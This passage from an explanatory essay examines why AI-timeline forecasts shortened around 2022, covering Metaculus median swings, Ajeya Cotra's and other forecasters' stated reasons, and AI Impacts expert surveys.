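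The size of the April drop is harder to justify. Alexander pointed out that it had halved the remaining time, from about 20 years to about 10. He thought there had been four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade, and the new ones seemed no more important to him than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. If each result of that size halved the remaining time, forecasts would have had almost no time left long before April 2022.

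Part of the decline also seems to have come before the papers. The median had already moved from 2047 to about 2042 by early April, roughly a third of the way to 2033. Gwern Branwen noticed something similar in the stronger question, in a discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023). A graph of that question's history showed the date moving later throughout 2021, then starting to fall steeply around December. He could have attributed a turn in February or later to Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato or DALL-E 2, but he remembered nothing pivotal in December.

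Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. To dsj, the graph looked more like one steep change in early 2022 with little movement afterwards. If the turn did come in December, dsj thought the explanation might be chain-of-thought prompting, which was attracting attention at about that time. This technique, in which a model writes out its reasoning, later helped Minerva. But LessWrong users were also reading Yudkowsky's debates with Christiano and his attack on biological anchors in December, so an earlier turning point does not rule out social influence.

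### A cascade among LessWrong readers?

Alexander also offered social influence as an explanation. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, and the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had already moved the forecast on a related question by a few percentage points. He thought "Death With Dignity" contained nothing new about timelines but had affected people more strongly than earlier posts because of its emotional framing. Many who had been moderately worried a few months before were now very worried. Alexander included himself among the people who were panicking. He feared an information cascade, as Raemon had in 2018, because the community was insular and Yudkowsky was persuasive.

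Metaculus can strengthen a cascade because it normally shows users the current median. A forecaster who sees the median fall suddenly may assume that the others know something and lower their own forecast too. That pushes the median down further, which can lead later visitors to do the same.

The timing offers some support for social influence. While readers were arguing over the fire-alarm post, one remarked that Metaculus forecasts had barely changed despite the papers. The author replied that a popular question might take months to catch up. The forecast date moved earlier within about a week, after the post had spread. The median then moved from November 2032 on 19 April, the day after Alexander publicised the drop, to January 2032 thirty-nine hours later, and none of the accounts mentions a new result from those two days. But the delay could also have arisen because people need time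 to read papers and update forecasts, and many do so only when something reminds them.

Other members of the community shared the worry about Yudkowsky's influence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published that June, argued that his track record was worse than its author had once believed. But LessWrong readers did not accept every alarming claim. Within days of the fire-alarm post, they pushed its author to back down publicly on what to do, though not on the forecast.

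### What 70 newcomers could do

Between March and April, the number of people forecasting on the weak question rose from 284 to 354. About 60 of the newcomers arrived within a few days. If the excitement attracted people who already had short timelines, the median would have fallen even without anyone changing their mind.

In the extreme case, all 70 newcomers gave early dates and none of the original 284 forecasters changed theirs. If, for simplicity, each forecast is a single date with equal weight, the median of the 354 forecasts is roughly the 177th earliest. The newcomers fill the first 70 places, so the median is the 107th earliest forecast from the original group, and 107 is 38% of 284. The new median is therefore the date that used to be the 38th percentile.

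The number of years that represents depends on how widely the old forecasts were spread. For the imaginary forecaster with a 25% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050, the 38th percentile is about 2045, five years before the median. The real drop was about nine years. If newcomers and earlier forecasters were equal in number, newcomers could explain the whole drop only if the original forecasts were spread more widely than the imaginary forecaster's.

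However, Metaculus describes its community prediction as a median weighted by recency, designed to respond to large changes of opinion. According to users of the site, the formula ranks the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. With 354 forecasts, the newest 70 get about 87% of the total weight. If those 70 all came from newcomers, the newcomers would almost entirely determine the published median.

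This makes the composition effect much stronger than the simple calculation suggests. But existing forecasters also move to the front of the ranking when they update, so 70 experienced people who had read the papers could have caused the same drop. The rise in numbers therefore makes it possible that newcomers moved the forecast, but doesn't prove it.

Experienced forecasters seem to have shortened their timelines too. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked when the site's best forecasters would, on that date, expect the first AGI. Its wording resembles the older title of the weak question, so it probably refers to that one. The answer on 1 July 2022 was June 2030, about 15 months later than the general median that week. If only excited newcomers had shortened their timelines, the top forecasters would presumably still have expected AGI in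 the 2040s. But this forecast came after Gato, so it can't show what they believed in April.

### Should a forecast swing this much?

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the Metaculus forecasters. After the April drop, he wrote that others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and that a sane person's beliefs should instead follow something like a random walk. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes the remark and criticises him for it.

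The principle is sound because it follows from how probabilities average. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and thinks there is an even chance that the coming year will bring a system as good as PaLM. If such a system would raise the estimate to 30%, the estimate must fall to 10% if the year passes without one, since the two results must average 20%. A forecaster who would stay at 20% without the system should already be at 25%. In general, anyone who expects their probability to rise, on average, already has a reason to raise it. The rule applies strictly to the probability of a fixed event, but only loosely to a median, which tends to move later as years pass without AGI.

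The same reasoning limits how much a probability should move in total. If a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all the changes until the answer is known should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). The medians would fit a crowd that put the chance of weak AGI by 2040 at 60% in 2020, 40% in October 2021 and 60% again in April 2022. The expected total would then be 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The two swings would account for 0.04 each, or a third of that total, in less than two years out of twenty.

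The forecast moved a lot but ended where it began. Either the evidence pointed one way and then the other, or the crowd overreacted at least once. Forecasters who moved to 2047 because a year had passed without a new GPT may have read too much into a gap between announcements, and the April papers would then have mainly corrected that mistake. A crowd's forecast can also move because its membership changes, even if no individual forecaster changes their mind. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were somewhat less accurate on questions where they had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26. Difficult questions probably produce both more movement and more error, so this doesn't show that the movement was a mistake.

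It is also unclear how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for predicting the direction in which the forecasts would move. He wondered whether Metaculus forecasts would be saner if users were asked to predict the site's own later forecast, and the question about top forecasters was close to that. It closed on 26 April 2022 with a median of May 2035 and half of the probability between 2031 and 2040. The result was June 2030, earlier than that whole range, so the question's 81 forecasters had not foreseen how far the date would fall. But Yudkowsky had published no probabilities of his own to compare with theirs. Another user pointed out that such a volatile forecast was very likely to move five years in each direction within three years. The forecast on the stronger question later did so, moving from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022 and later back to 2038.

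### What would settle it

Metaculus has to store each user's dated forecasts to score them, and those records could be used to answer much of the question. The most useful test would be to track the median forecast of only the 284 people who had forecast before the papers appeared, counting each person equally. A fall of nearly nine years would mean that newcomers were not the main cause, while little change would mean that the drop came mostly from changes in who was forecasting and how the site weighted them.

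The exact times of the forecast updates would help to separate the effect of the papers from that of the posts. Updates in the hours after PaLM's announcement would suggest that forecasters were responding to evidence, while a wave of updates after the fire-alarm post or Alexander's article would suggest social influence. Comparing users who could see the community median with those who had chosen to hide it would also help, since only the first group could have copied the crowd directly. Reasons that forecasters wrote down before the drop became news would be better evidence than explanations they gave afterwards.

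Some cases would remain ambiguous even then. For example, a forecaster may have read the PaLM paper because an alarmed friend recommended it, and so responded to both the paper and the friend. Until someone analyses the individual records, the drop in Metaculus forecasts gives little independent support to the short timelines on LessWrong, because many of the same people may have produced both.

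## What reasons did people give for moving to shorter timelines?

Several people published their reasons for shortening their timelines in 2022. Cotra gave the fullest account in her August update, which lists seven reasons to expect transformative AI sooner and some weaker ones to expect it later. The most important came from reconsidering what AI would have to do to transform the world, and only a few came from new results. Other people relied more on what language models could already do, or on the amount of computation that training would soon use.

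### How far Cotra moved

In August 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Dividing this forecast and her 2020 one into the same periods shows where the probability went:

| Period | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2037 to 2050 | 35% | 25% |
| After 2050, or never | 50% | 40% |

To measure the change for 2036, she compared odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

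(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

The new forecast makes sense if what she had learned and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio is only 1.5. Her reasons therefore raised her odds of transformative AI by 2036 much more than her odds of it by 2050.

Cotra expected her numbers to be volatile, and readers soon found oddities in them. She had written that her probability now rose from 10% to 60% between about 2026 and 2050. Together with her estimates of 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, this implied a 10% chance in the four years to 2026, only 5% in the next four, and 20% in the six after that. She agreed that 10% by 2026 seemed a bit high and was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028.

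Readers also questioned why Cotra's probability of transformative AI fell from almost 4% a year in the late 2030s to 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended the drop, arguing that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and that companies would find it hard to keep increasing their budgets so fast if the boom had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s. A reader replied that nobody could be sure the slowdown would come around 2040, and that this uncertainty should make the drop more gradual.

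### Would automating AI research be enough?

The first reason Cotra listed was that she now thought a less capable model could be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything people do in remote jobs, especially scientific research. Copies of it would act as a huge number of extra scientists, and technology would advance explosively. By 2022 she thought a model that could do most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. It would speed up AI progress many times over, and the resulting better AI could then automate the rest of science.

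Cotra gave a simplified example in which human researchers would need ten years, from some date, to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly got AI systems that made their field advance ten times faster, they would need only one year, and the AI scientist would arrive nine years earlier. She therefore expected the transformation itself to come sooner, and wasn't just using the word "transformative" loosely.

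The example assumes that human work limits the pace of AI research. One reader objected that computation is often the limit, especially for research on the largest models. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes only the other half ten times faster, the total falls to five and a half years. Even infinitely fast researchers would need five. The reader cited the record scores on MATH and MMLU, attributing them to simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation. Minerva only partly supports this, because its gains came largely from better methods.

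Another reader accepted that AI could search through small changes to network designs and training methods, because researchers can test each one. But the reader thought the search might find only the easy improvements, and asked for evidence that these would add up to a tenfold gain in efficiency. The reader thought inventing a much better way for AI to learn looked more like research in any other science.

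Cotra expected the automation to be gradual, with programming tools taking over more and more complex parts of a researcher's work, perhaps quickly but without a single sudden jump. In the October 2025 interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she still thought that AI might soon automate AI research and greatly accelerate progress. Other forecasters have since made automated programming a separate milestone. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

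### What would an AI researcher have to learn?

Lowering the bar also changed Cotra's view of horizon length, the amount of experience behind each data point in training. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, as people do. Teaching it to do this might require having it master many hard video games or new kinds of mathematics from scratch, with each one counting as a single data point. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

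Cotra had seen little evidence since then that such training was becoming more efficient. Some people pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of experience with each. Cotra replied that the program spent those hours learning how the game behaves, for example that the paddle moves left and right, which a person would grasp in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. A reader thought this comparison unfair because the person has already spent years watching objects move.

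She changed her mind because she came to think that an AI doing AI research might not need the ability. It could train on an enormous amount of material from its own field, including public code, companies' private code and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Code also contains most of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it.

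In Cotra's 2020 model, the medium-horizon anchor requires about 3,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon one. She had expected effective compute to grow by at most 2.6 times a year after 2025, and at that rate a 3,000-fold increase takes more than eight years. She moved only part of her probability to short horizons, so her median shifted by less than that.

She also gave explicit weight to an approach that would take even less computation, scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. She had thought of this in 2020 but had not made it a separate anchor. The middle of her short-horizon range was about 32 subjective seconds, while a language model has a horizon of about one second, so the new anchor needs about one thirty-second as much computation. A project could still train the model further by trial and error, if this took far less data than the original training.

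### Faster progress and cheaper hardware

In 2020 Cotra had extended past trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending without thinking much about how they affect one another. She now thought it better to ask how much progress each increase in research spending produces. If AI products make money, companies will spend more on developing chips and algorithms, and progress will outpace the old trends. AI that is not yet transformative could also do part of the research. Davidson was already studying these effects and included them in his 2023 model.

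The continued success of deep learning gave her a weaker reason. She had assumed an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would be enough, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Those techniques were still improving in 2022, which should raise the 80% only slightly. For example, if techniques that were going to fail had a one-in-four chance of visibly stalling within two years, seeing no stall would raise the probability to 84%.

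Cotra saw the results of Steinhardt's contest as some reason to shorten her timeline, though she was unsure how much. She had not followed particular abilities closely, because comparisons with the brain are of little use for predicting near-term test scores. As an example, she asked how good a mouse would be at programming if people had bred it for millennia to write code.

Her last reason was that she had overestimated the price of computation. She had assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, but a newer chip offered about 2.5 times more for the money, large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the price she had used, and engineers had learned to use about 1.5 times more of a chip's capacity. Together, these make computation almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed. At growth of 2.6 times a year, that brings the forecast forward by a little over two years.

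Cotra attributed her changes mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people". Her list of reasons is consistent with this, since only the progress of deep learning, the benchmark results and part of the hardware correction involve events after she finished the report. She thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, for discussions behind three of the other four reasons.

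Cotra's list does not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved least accurate. A reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested a doubling every year. Later data supported a move toward shorter timelines, but Cotra had made hers mostly for other reasons.

### Did Chinchilla make AGI look closer or further away?

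Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason for a longer timeline. Her 2020 report had assumed that the data needed to train a network grows in proportion to N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but Chinchilla suggested that it grows in proportion to N. Scaled up from GPT-3's size, her brain-sized network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 4.4 times as much data under the new exponent as under the old one. Because she had fixed the network's size in advance, training it now seemed to require more compute.

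One reader thought she had this backwards, because laboratories could still train models the old way, so discovering a cheaper way could only bring AGI closer. Someone else explained that the answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Chinchilla raises the estimated cost of AGI for a forecaster who takes the parameter count from the brain and assumes that the brain learned from about the optimal amount of data, but lowers it for one who thinks AGI requires reaching a particular loss.

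But the brain may not be a good guide to the best size for a network. A network with far fewer connections might match the brain by training on the whole internet, which is far more than a person can read in a lifetime. A defender of large networks replied that they learn faster from the same new data, and that such fast learning is the part of intelligence that matters most for AGI.

Cotra had just argued that an AI researcher may not need to learn new skills quickly, which weakens that defence. On her new view, Chinchilla looks more like a reason to shorten a timeline, as long as there is enough text. Readers also disagreed about whether there is enough. One quoted an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, compared with a median requirement of 22 trillion data points in Cotra's report. Another expected laboratories to find ways to use less data within two years, because they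 had had little reason to look before Chinchilla.

She also gave a commercial reason for a longer timeline. She was surprised that companies had not sold more valuable language-model products, such as assistants that write emails and do simple shopping. She took this to mean that either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or making them economically useful was harder than she had thought. Three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a reader suggested that large companies were holding products back for fear of scandal.

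### What Cotra still doubted, and how she might be biased

Cotra still rejected several claims that often accompany short timelines. She did not expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI much more general. She gave only about a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that the company that trained it would be worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology companies. A small laboratory might well grow large before it succeeded, though. She also doubted that humanity would pass a "point of no return" long before transformative AI, because even at a very late stage people could still do something as drastic as shutting down all the data centres.

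Cotra described pressures on her judgement in both directions. A big change would make people think less of her earlier forecast, so she had an incentive to move slowly and hope that her first answer would turn out right. But most of her friends and colleagues were intuitively convinced of short timelines, and short timelines also helped to justify the careers that she and many of them had devoted to AI risk.

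For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She thought nearly everyone else, including economists and machine-learning researchers, would probably have said they were too short. Yet she noticed that she wasn't very curious about their objections and spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI advances quickly.

This is a reason to be careful about treating the length of her list as evidence. Someone who mostly hears arguments for shorter timelines will collect more of them, even if there are equally good arguments for longer ones. A later critic found it suspicious that further thought had moved her in the same direction as the opinions of people around her. However, the hardware correction doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and readers can judge the argument about automated research for themselves. Her friends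 may have influenced which assumptions she reconsidered more than the conclusions she reached.

### Three other forecasts

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster of AI progress, had a reputation on LessWrong for long timelines. In April 2022 he offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. By December, when he wrote *Updating my AI timelines*, his median for transformative AI was about 2047 and his most likely year was about 2035. He set a high bar for transformative AI, dating it to the first year in which world economic output grows by more than 30% or an event of similar importance occurs.

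Barnett had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin the answer. Using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this would be about as hard for them as summarising a document. He was mainly correcting his own underestimate, since he had tried GPT-3 earlier without finding good prompts for it. He did not think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He also took more seriously the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, and that AI would speed up its own development.

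Barnett listed other people's opinions among his reasons, whereas Cotra treated her friends' views as a possible bias. He saw almost everyone moving to shorter timelines, except people already at 5 to 15 years and a few others, such as the economist Robin Hanson. He thought this justified a substantial change, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. That reasoning holds only if the others had their own reasons and were not caught up in the kind of cascade Raemon had feared in 2018.

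Barnett's forecast was ten years later than the 2037 median of a model he had built. The extra years allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the approach was fundamentally wrong. He had previously imagined that regulation would delay AI by 20 years, but now thought 3 to 10 more reasonable. One reader doubted even that, arguing that effective compute was doubling more than once a year, so a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay AI by only months. Barnett was thinking of stricter measures, and gave a more than 10% chance to controls that would cut the largest companies' effective compute by over 99%.

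The best objection to Barnett's forecast of explosive growth is that AI could become dangerous while people still do most of the work in the economy, so the forecast date may be too late to be useful to anyone worried about risk. Barnett agreed that this could happen, and said that his timeline for AGI might be a lot shorter, depending on the definition of AGI.

In September 2022 a LessWrong user called porby gave a median estimate of about 2030 for AGI in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*. Porby's main premise was that people underestimate what a simple predictor of text can learn. Porby argued that the limited computation a transformer does for each token doesn't prove that it can't solve hard problems, since the same reasoning would have led porby in 2016 to call the language models of 2022 impossible. A model can also write out intermediate steps, as Minerva did, so it has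 less to compute at each step. Porby concluded that if a complex technique would help a model predict text, nobody can be confident that the model won't learn it.

That is a good reason not to declare an ability out of reach, but it doesn't show when the ability will appear. As nostalgebraist had argued, a skill that barely affects the loss might appear only in models far too large for anyone to train. A forecast of 2030 based on porby's premise also needs an estimate of how much computation the missing skills require.

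Jacob Cannell argued for short timelines in *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (October 2022), giving about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. His premise was that total training computation predicts the abilities of both brains and artificial networks fairly well. He estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 10²³ FLOP by age 30, and that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This comparison resembles Cotra's lifetime anchor without the thousandfold increase she added.

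If Cannell's comparison were enough, GPT-3 should already have been an AGI. Cannell answered that GPT-3 corresponded at best to the brain's language areas, perhaps a tenth of the whole, and that people learn from better material in a more useful order. He may have been right, but in that case ability depends on the quality and order of the data as well as on total computation, so computation alone can't predict when AGI will arrive. Another reader doubted that people held long timelines because of their views about the brain's efficiency. If they didn't, Cannell's comparison would not change their minds.

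### Which reasons recur

| Forecaster | Forecast | Of what | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August | Median 2040 | Transformative AI | Automating AI research would be enough |
| Porby, September | Median about 2030 | AGI | Text predictors can learn more than people expect |
| Cannell, October | 75% by 2032 | AGI | Training computation predicts ability |
| Barnett, December | Median 2047 | World output growing over 30% in a year, or similar | Language models reason better than he had thought |

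The forecasts are for different events, so the forecasters disagree less than the gaps between their dates suggest. All four thought existing methods would achieve a lot with more computation. Cotra and Barnett both expected AI to speed up its own development and came to expect more spending on AI.

Some people also shortened their timelines because they were catching up on progress they had missed. One effective altruist suggested that many had paid little attention to AI's abilities until the impressive public results of 2022. Barnett's account fits this explanation well, and Cotra's fits it in part. People who updated for this reason learned that AI was further along than they had thought, which doesn't mean that progress had sped up.

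In an exchange under Barnett's post, Daniel Kokotajlo and a sceptic with a much longer timeline disagreed largely about whether AI could automate research. The sceptic roughly agreed with Kokotajlo's 2021 story about how AI would develop up to 2026, but expected a smaller economic impact. Kokotajlo thought the programming and research assistants in his story could automate large parts of the search for better algorithms, so AGI would follow soon afterwards. The sceptic expected AI to stay limited to short, self-contained tasks and companies not to trust it unsupervised with work such as ordering a factory's materials, where a single mistake could stop production.

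## Did machine-learning researchers as a whole shorten their forecasts?

Machine-learning researchers as a whole hardly shortened their forecasts before 2023. In 2016, several hundred authors from the two main machine-learning conferences together gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months after PaLM and Chinchilla, the date had moved only to 2059. The change that Cotra noticed in August 2022 had therefore not reached the field as a whole. The date fell to 2047 in the next survey, in October 2023, when researchers had had most of a year to use ChatGPT. The surveys measure opinion crudely, though, and rewording the question can move the answer by 70 years or more.

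Some people on the forums had expected a different result. In the argument over the fire-alarm post, one reader pointed out that the first survey predated the first GPT model, and wrote that a new survey would certainly give a median before 2060. After the results came out in August, another reader, who had upvoted that comment, wrote that it had turned out mostly wrong. The median was initially reported as 2059, which made the prediction literally correct by one year, but AI Impacts later revised it to 2060. The second reader still thought the researchers were mistaken, but also thought it was important that the forum had failed to predict their opinion.

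### Four surveys from 2016 to 2023

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led three of the four surveys, which are described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the other survey, a separate 2019 follow-up to the first.

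| Survey | Authors contacted | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | 2,652, from the same two | 524 (20%) | not comparable | 2060, for a lower bar |
| June to August 2022 | about 4,271, from the same two | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2059, later revised to 2060 |
| October 2023 | 18,459, from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 |

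In its surveys, AI Impacts asked respondents when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person received only some of the questions. In 2022, 461 people gave usable answers about HLMI.

AI Impacts described the 2022 timeline as about eight years shorter than the 2016 one, because the median time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. The forecast date moved only two years earlier, or one year after AI Impacts improved its data cleaning. Since a median drifts later as years pass without HLMI, staying at about 2060 implies a slight shortening, but a much smaller one than the changes on LessWrong.

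The 2019 survey also found no shortening. Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. This is an easier target than HLMI, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers analysed the same way.

They also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076. Asking the same people the same question is the best way to measure a change of opinion, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison also ended before GPT-3. Only about 45 people took part in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, according to Asterisk, so the comparison between those years is mostly between different people.

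The evidence that forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023 is much stronger. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested the change among respondents who had answered one form of the question and found a difference of about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 17. The wider range of conferences doesn't explain the change, because in 2023 authors from the two original conferences gave almost exactly the same date for HLMI as the others.

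### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It then fits a gamma curve, which rises from 0 to 100% over time, by choosing the shape and scale parameters that bring the curve closest to the three answers.

The next step is to average everyone's curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI within t years, the combined forecast of n people is:

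P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date is the year when P(t) reaches 50%. It is not the median respondent's answer, and it may not match any respondent's answer. For example, suppose two researchers each think HLMI has a constant chance of arriving each year until it does, but one has a median of 15 years and the other a median of 100. After 34 years, the first gives a 79% chance that HLMI has arrived and the second gives 21%. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 34 years.

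Real respondents disagreed about as widely. Grace (2022) plotted the individual curves in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and found that nearly every combination of date and probability had at least one respondent who roughly endorsed it. The combined date could therefore stay stable even if a group had moved to very short timelines.

At most a fifth of respondents in 2022 can have had a median of 2029 or earlier for HLMI. Anyone with such a median gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2029, and the average across all respondents was 10%. The true share was probably much smaller, because other respondents also gave 2029 some probability. If many researchers had moved to very short timelines since 2016, the 10% date should have become earlier, but it was four years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one.

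A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. In 2022, AI Impacts replaced answers of "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given. In 2023, it replaced them with 100 million years. Zhang and colleagues combined their curves differently, by taking the median of each parameter, which makes the combined curve steeper. This choice hardly affected their 50% date, but it can greatly affect the early and late parts of a forecast.

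### All tasks or all occupations?

AI Impacts asked some respondents about the "full automation of labour" instead of HLMI. This means that for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. The answers were very different:

| 50% chance by | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
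|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Researchers lengthened their forecast on the occupations question by 26 years between 2016 and 2022. Only 97 people answered it in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the answers do not support a shift to shorter timelines. AI Impacts left these answers out of its main figure in 2022 and warned that the published date was probably earlier than an overall estimate would be.

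Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. Respondents also reach the occupations question only after forecasting the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and naming a job they think will be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also count an occupation as automated only once employers have replaced the workers, despite instructions to the contrary.

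A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. In 2022, some respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% date 29 years away. Others estimated the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, and their answers put that date 46 years away. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34 years. Both versions therefore gave a date about 11 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, which is good evidence that opinion changed. The opinion itself is much harder to determine, because the two halves of the sample differed by 17 years in each survey.

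Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far below the 93 they gave for all occupations. This gives only modest support to the HLMI figure, because one area can reach human level without AI reaching it everywhere.

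### Forecasts that events could test

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander, writing in Asterisk, compared the forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Of the dates he could judge, six were too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander graded that as exactly right.

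The 2022 respondents did far worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast and eight outside the 90% range. Some had already been reached when the survey went out. For instance, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. People may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do. That wouldn't explain the forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

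Alexander suspected that people were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. He connected this with "Platt's law", the joke that forecasts of human-level AI are always about 30 years away. If respondents gave the same number of years in both surveys, every date would move six years later between 2016 and 2022. If they had stable beliefs and learned nothing new, the dates would stay the same. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. His 2022 figures also include many round numbers, with half of the 32 medians exactly five years away and another six exactly ten.

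This habit would explain why researchers' forecasts from 2016 look so accurate and those from 2022 so poor. Medium-hard tasks seemed five or ten years away to them in both years, and in 2016 that happened to be correct. The comparison is limited because judging whether AI has passed a milestone is subjective, and as few as 24 people forecast some of the milestones in 2016.

Researchers did shorten some forecasts in the areas where language models were improving, but they did not conclude that HLMI was closer. Between 2016 and 2022, their median date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2046 to 2032, and their date for AI matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027. Zhang and colleagues had already found a large drop for the novel in 2019, and thought that progress in language processing might explain it.

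From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move earlier. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, the forecast date was still later than the one given in 2016.

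### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The researchers closest to GPT-3 worked on language processing. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed them in May and June 2022, and 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part, according to Grace and colleagues. Michael's group asked about AGI and about scale but did not ask respondents to forecast a date. Respondents split roughly in half on whether AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

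Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, given the data and computation that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. The 17% figure supports Gwern Branwen's claim, made that same May, that belief in scaling was still a minority position, although the survey statement concerned language applications and not AGI.

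The wrong guesses suggest how a small group's opinion can be mistaken for a whole field's. Supporters of scaling worked at the best-known laboratories and produced widely discussed results, so even specialists thought they were nearly three times as common as they were. Someone following the field through LessWrong could easily make the same mistake. Only about 5% of the target population responded, so the exact shares are uncertain. But respondents were guessing how their fellow respondents would answer, so the low response rate cannot by itself explain the gap between 17% and 47%.

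### Why was the field's forecast later than the forum's?

In the summer of 2022 Cotra's median was about 2040, some 20 years earlier than the survey's. One participant in the fire-alarm discussion had found a median of 25 years until AGI in the five most upvoted timelines by LessWrong users, compared with 37 years until HLMI in the survey. But Grace and colleagues list Holden Karnofsky's 2021 median as 2060, the same as the field's.

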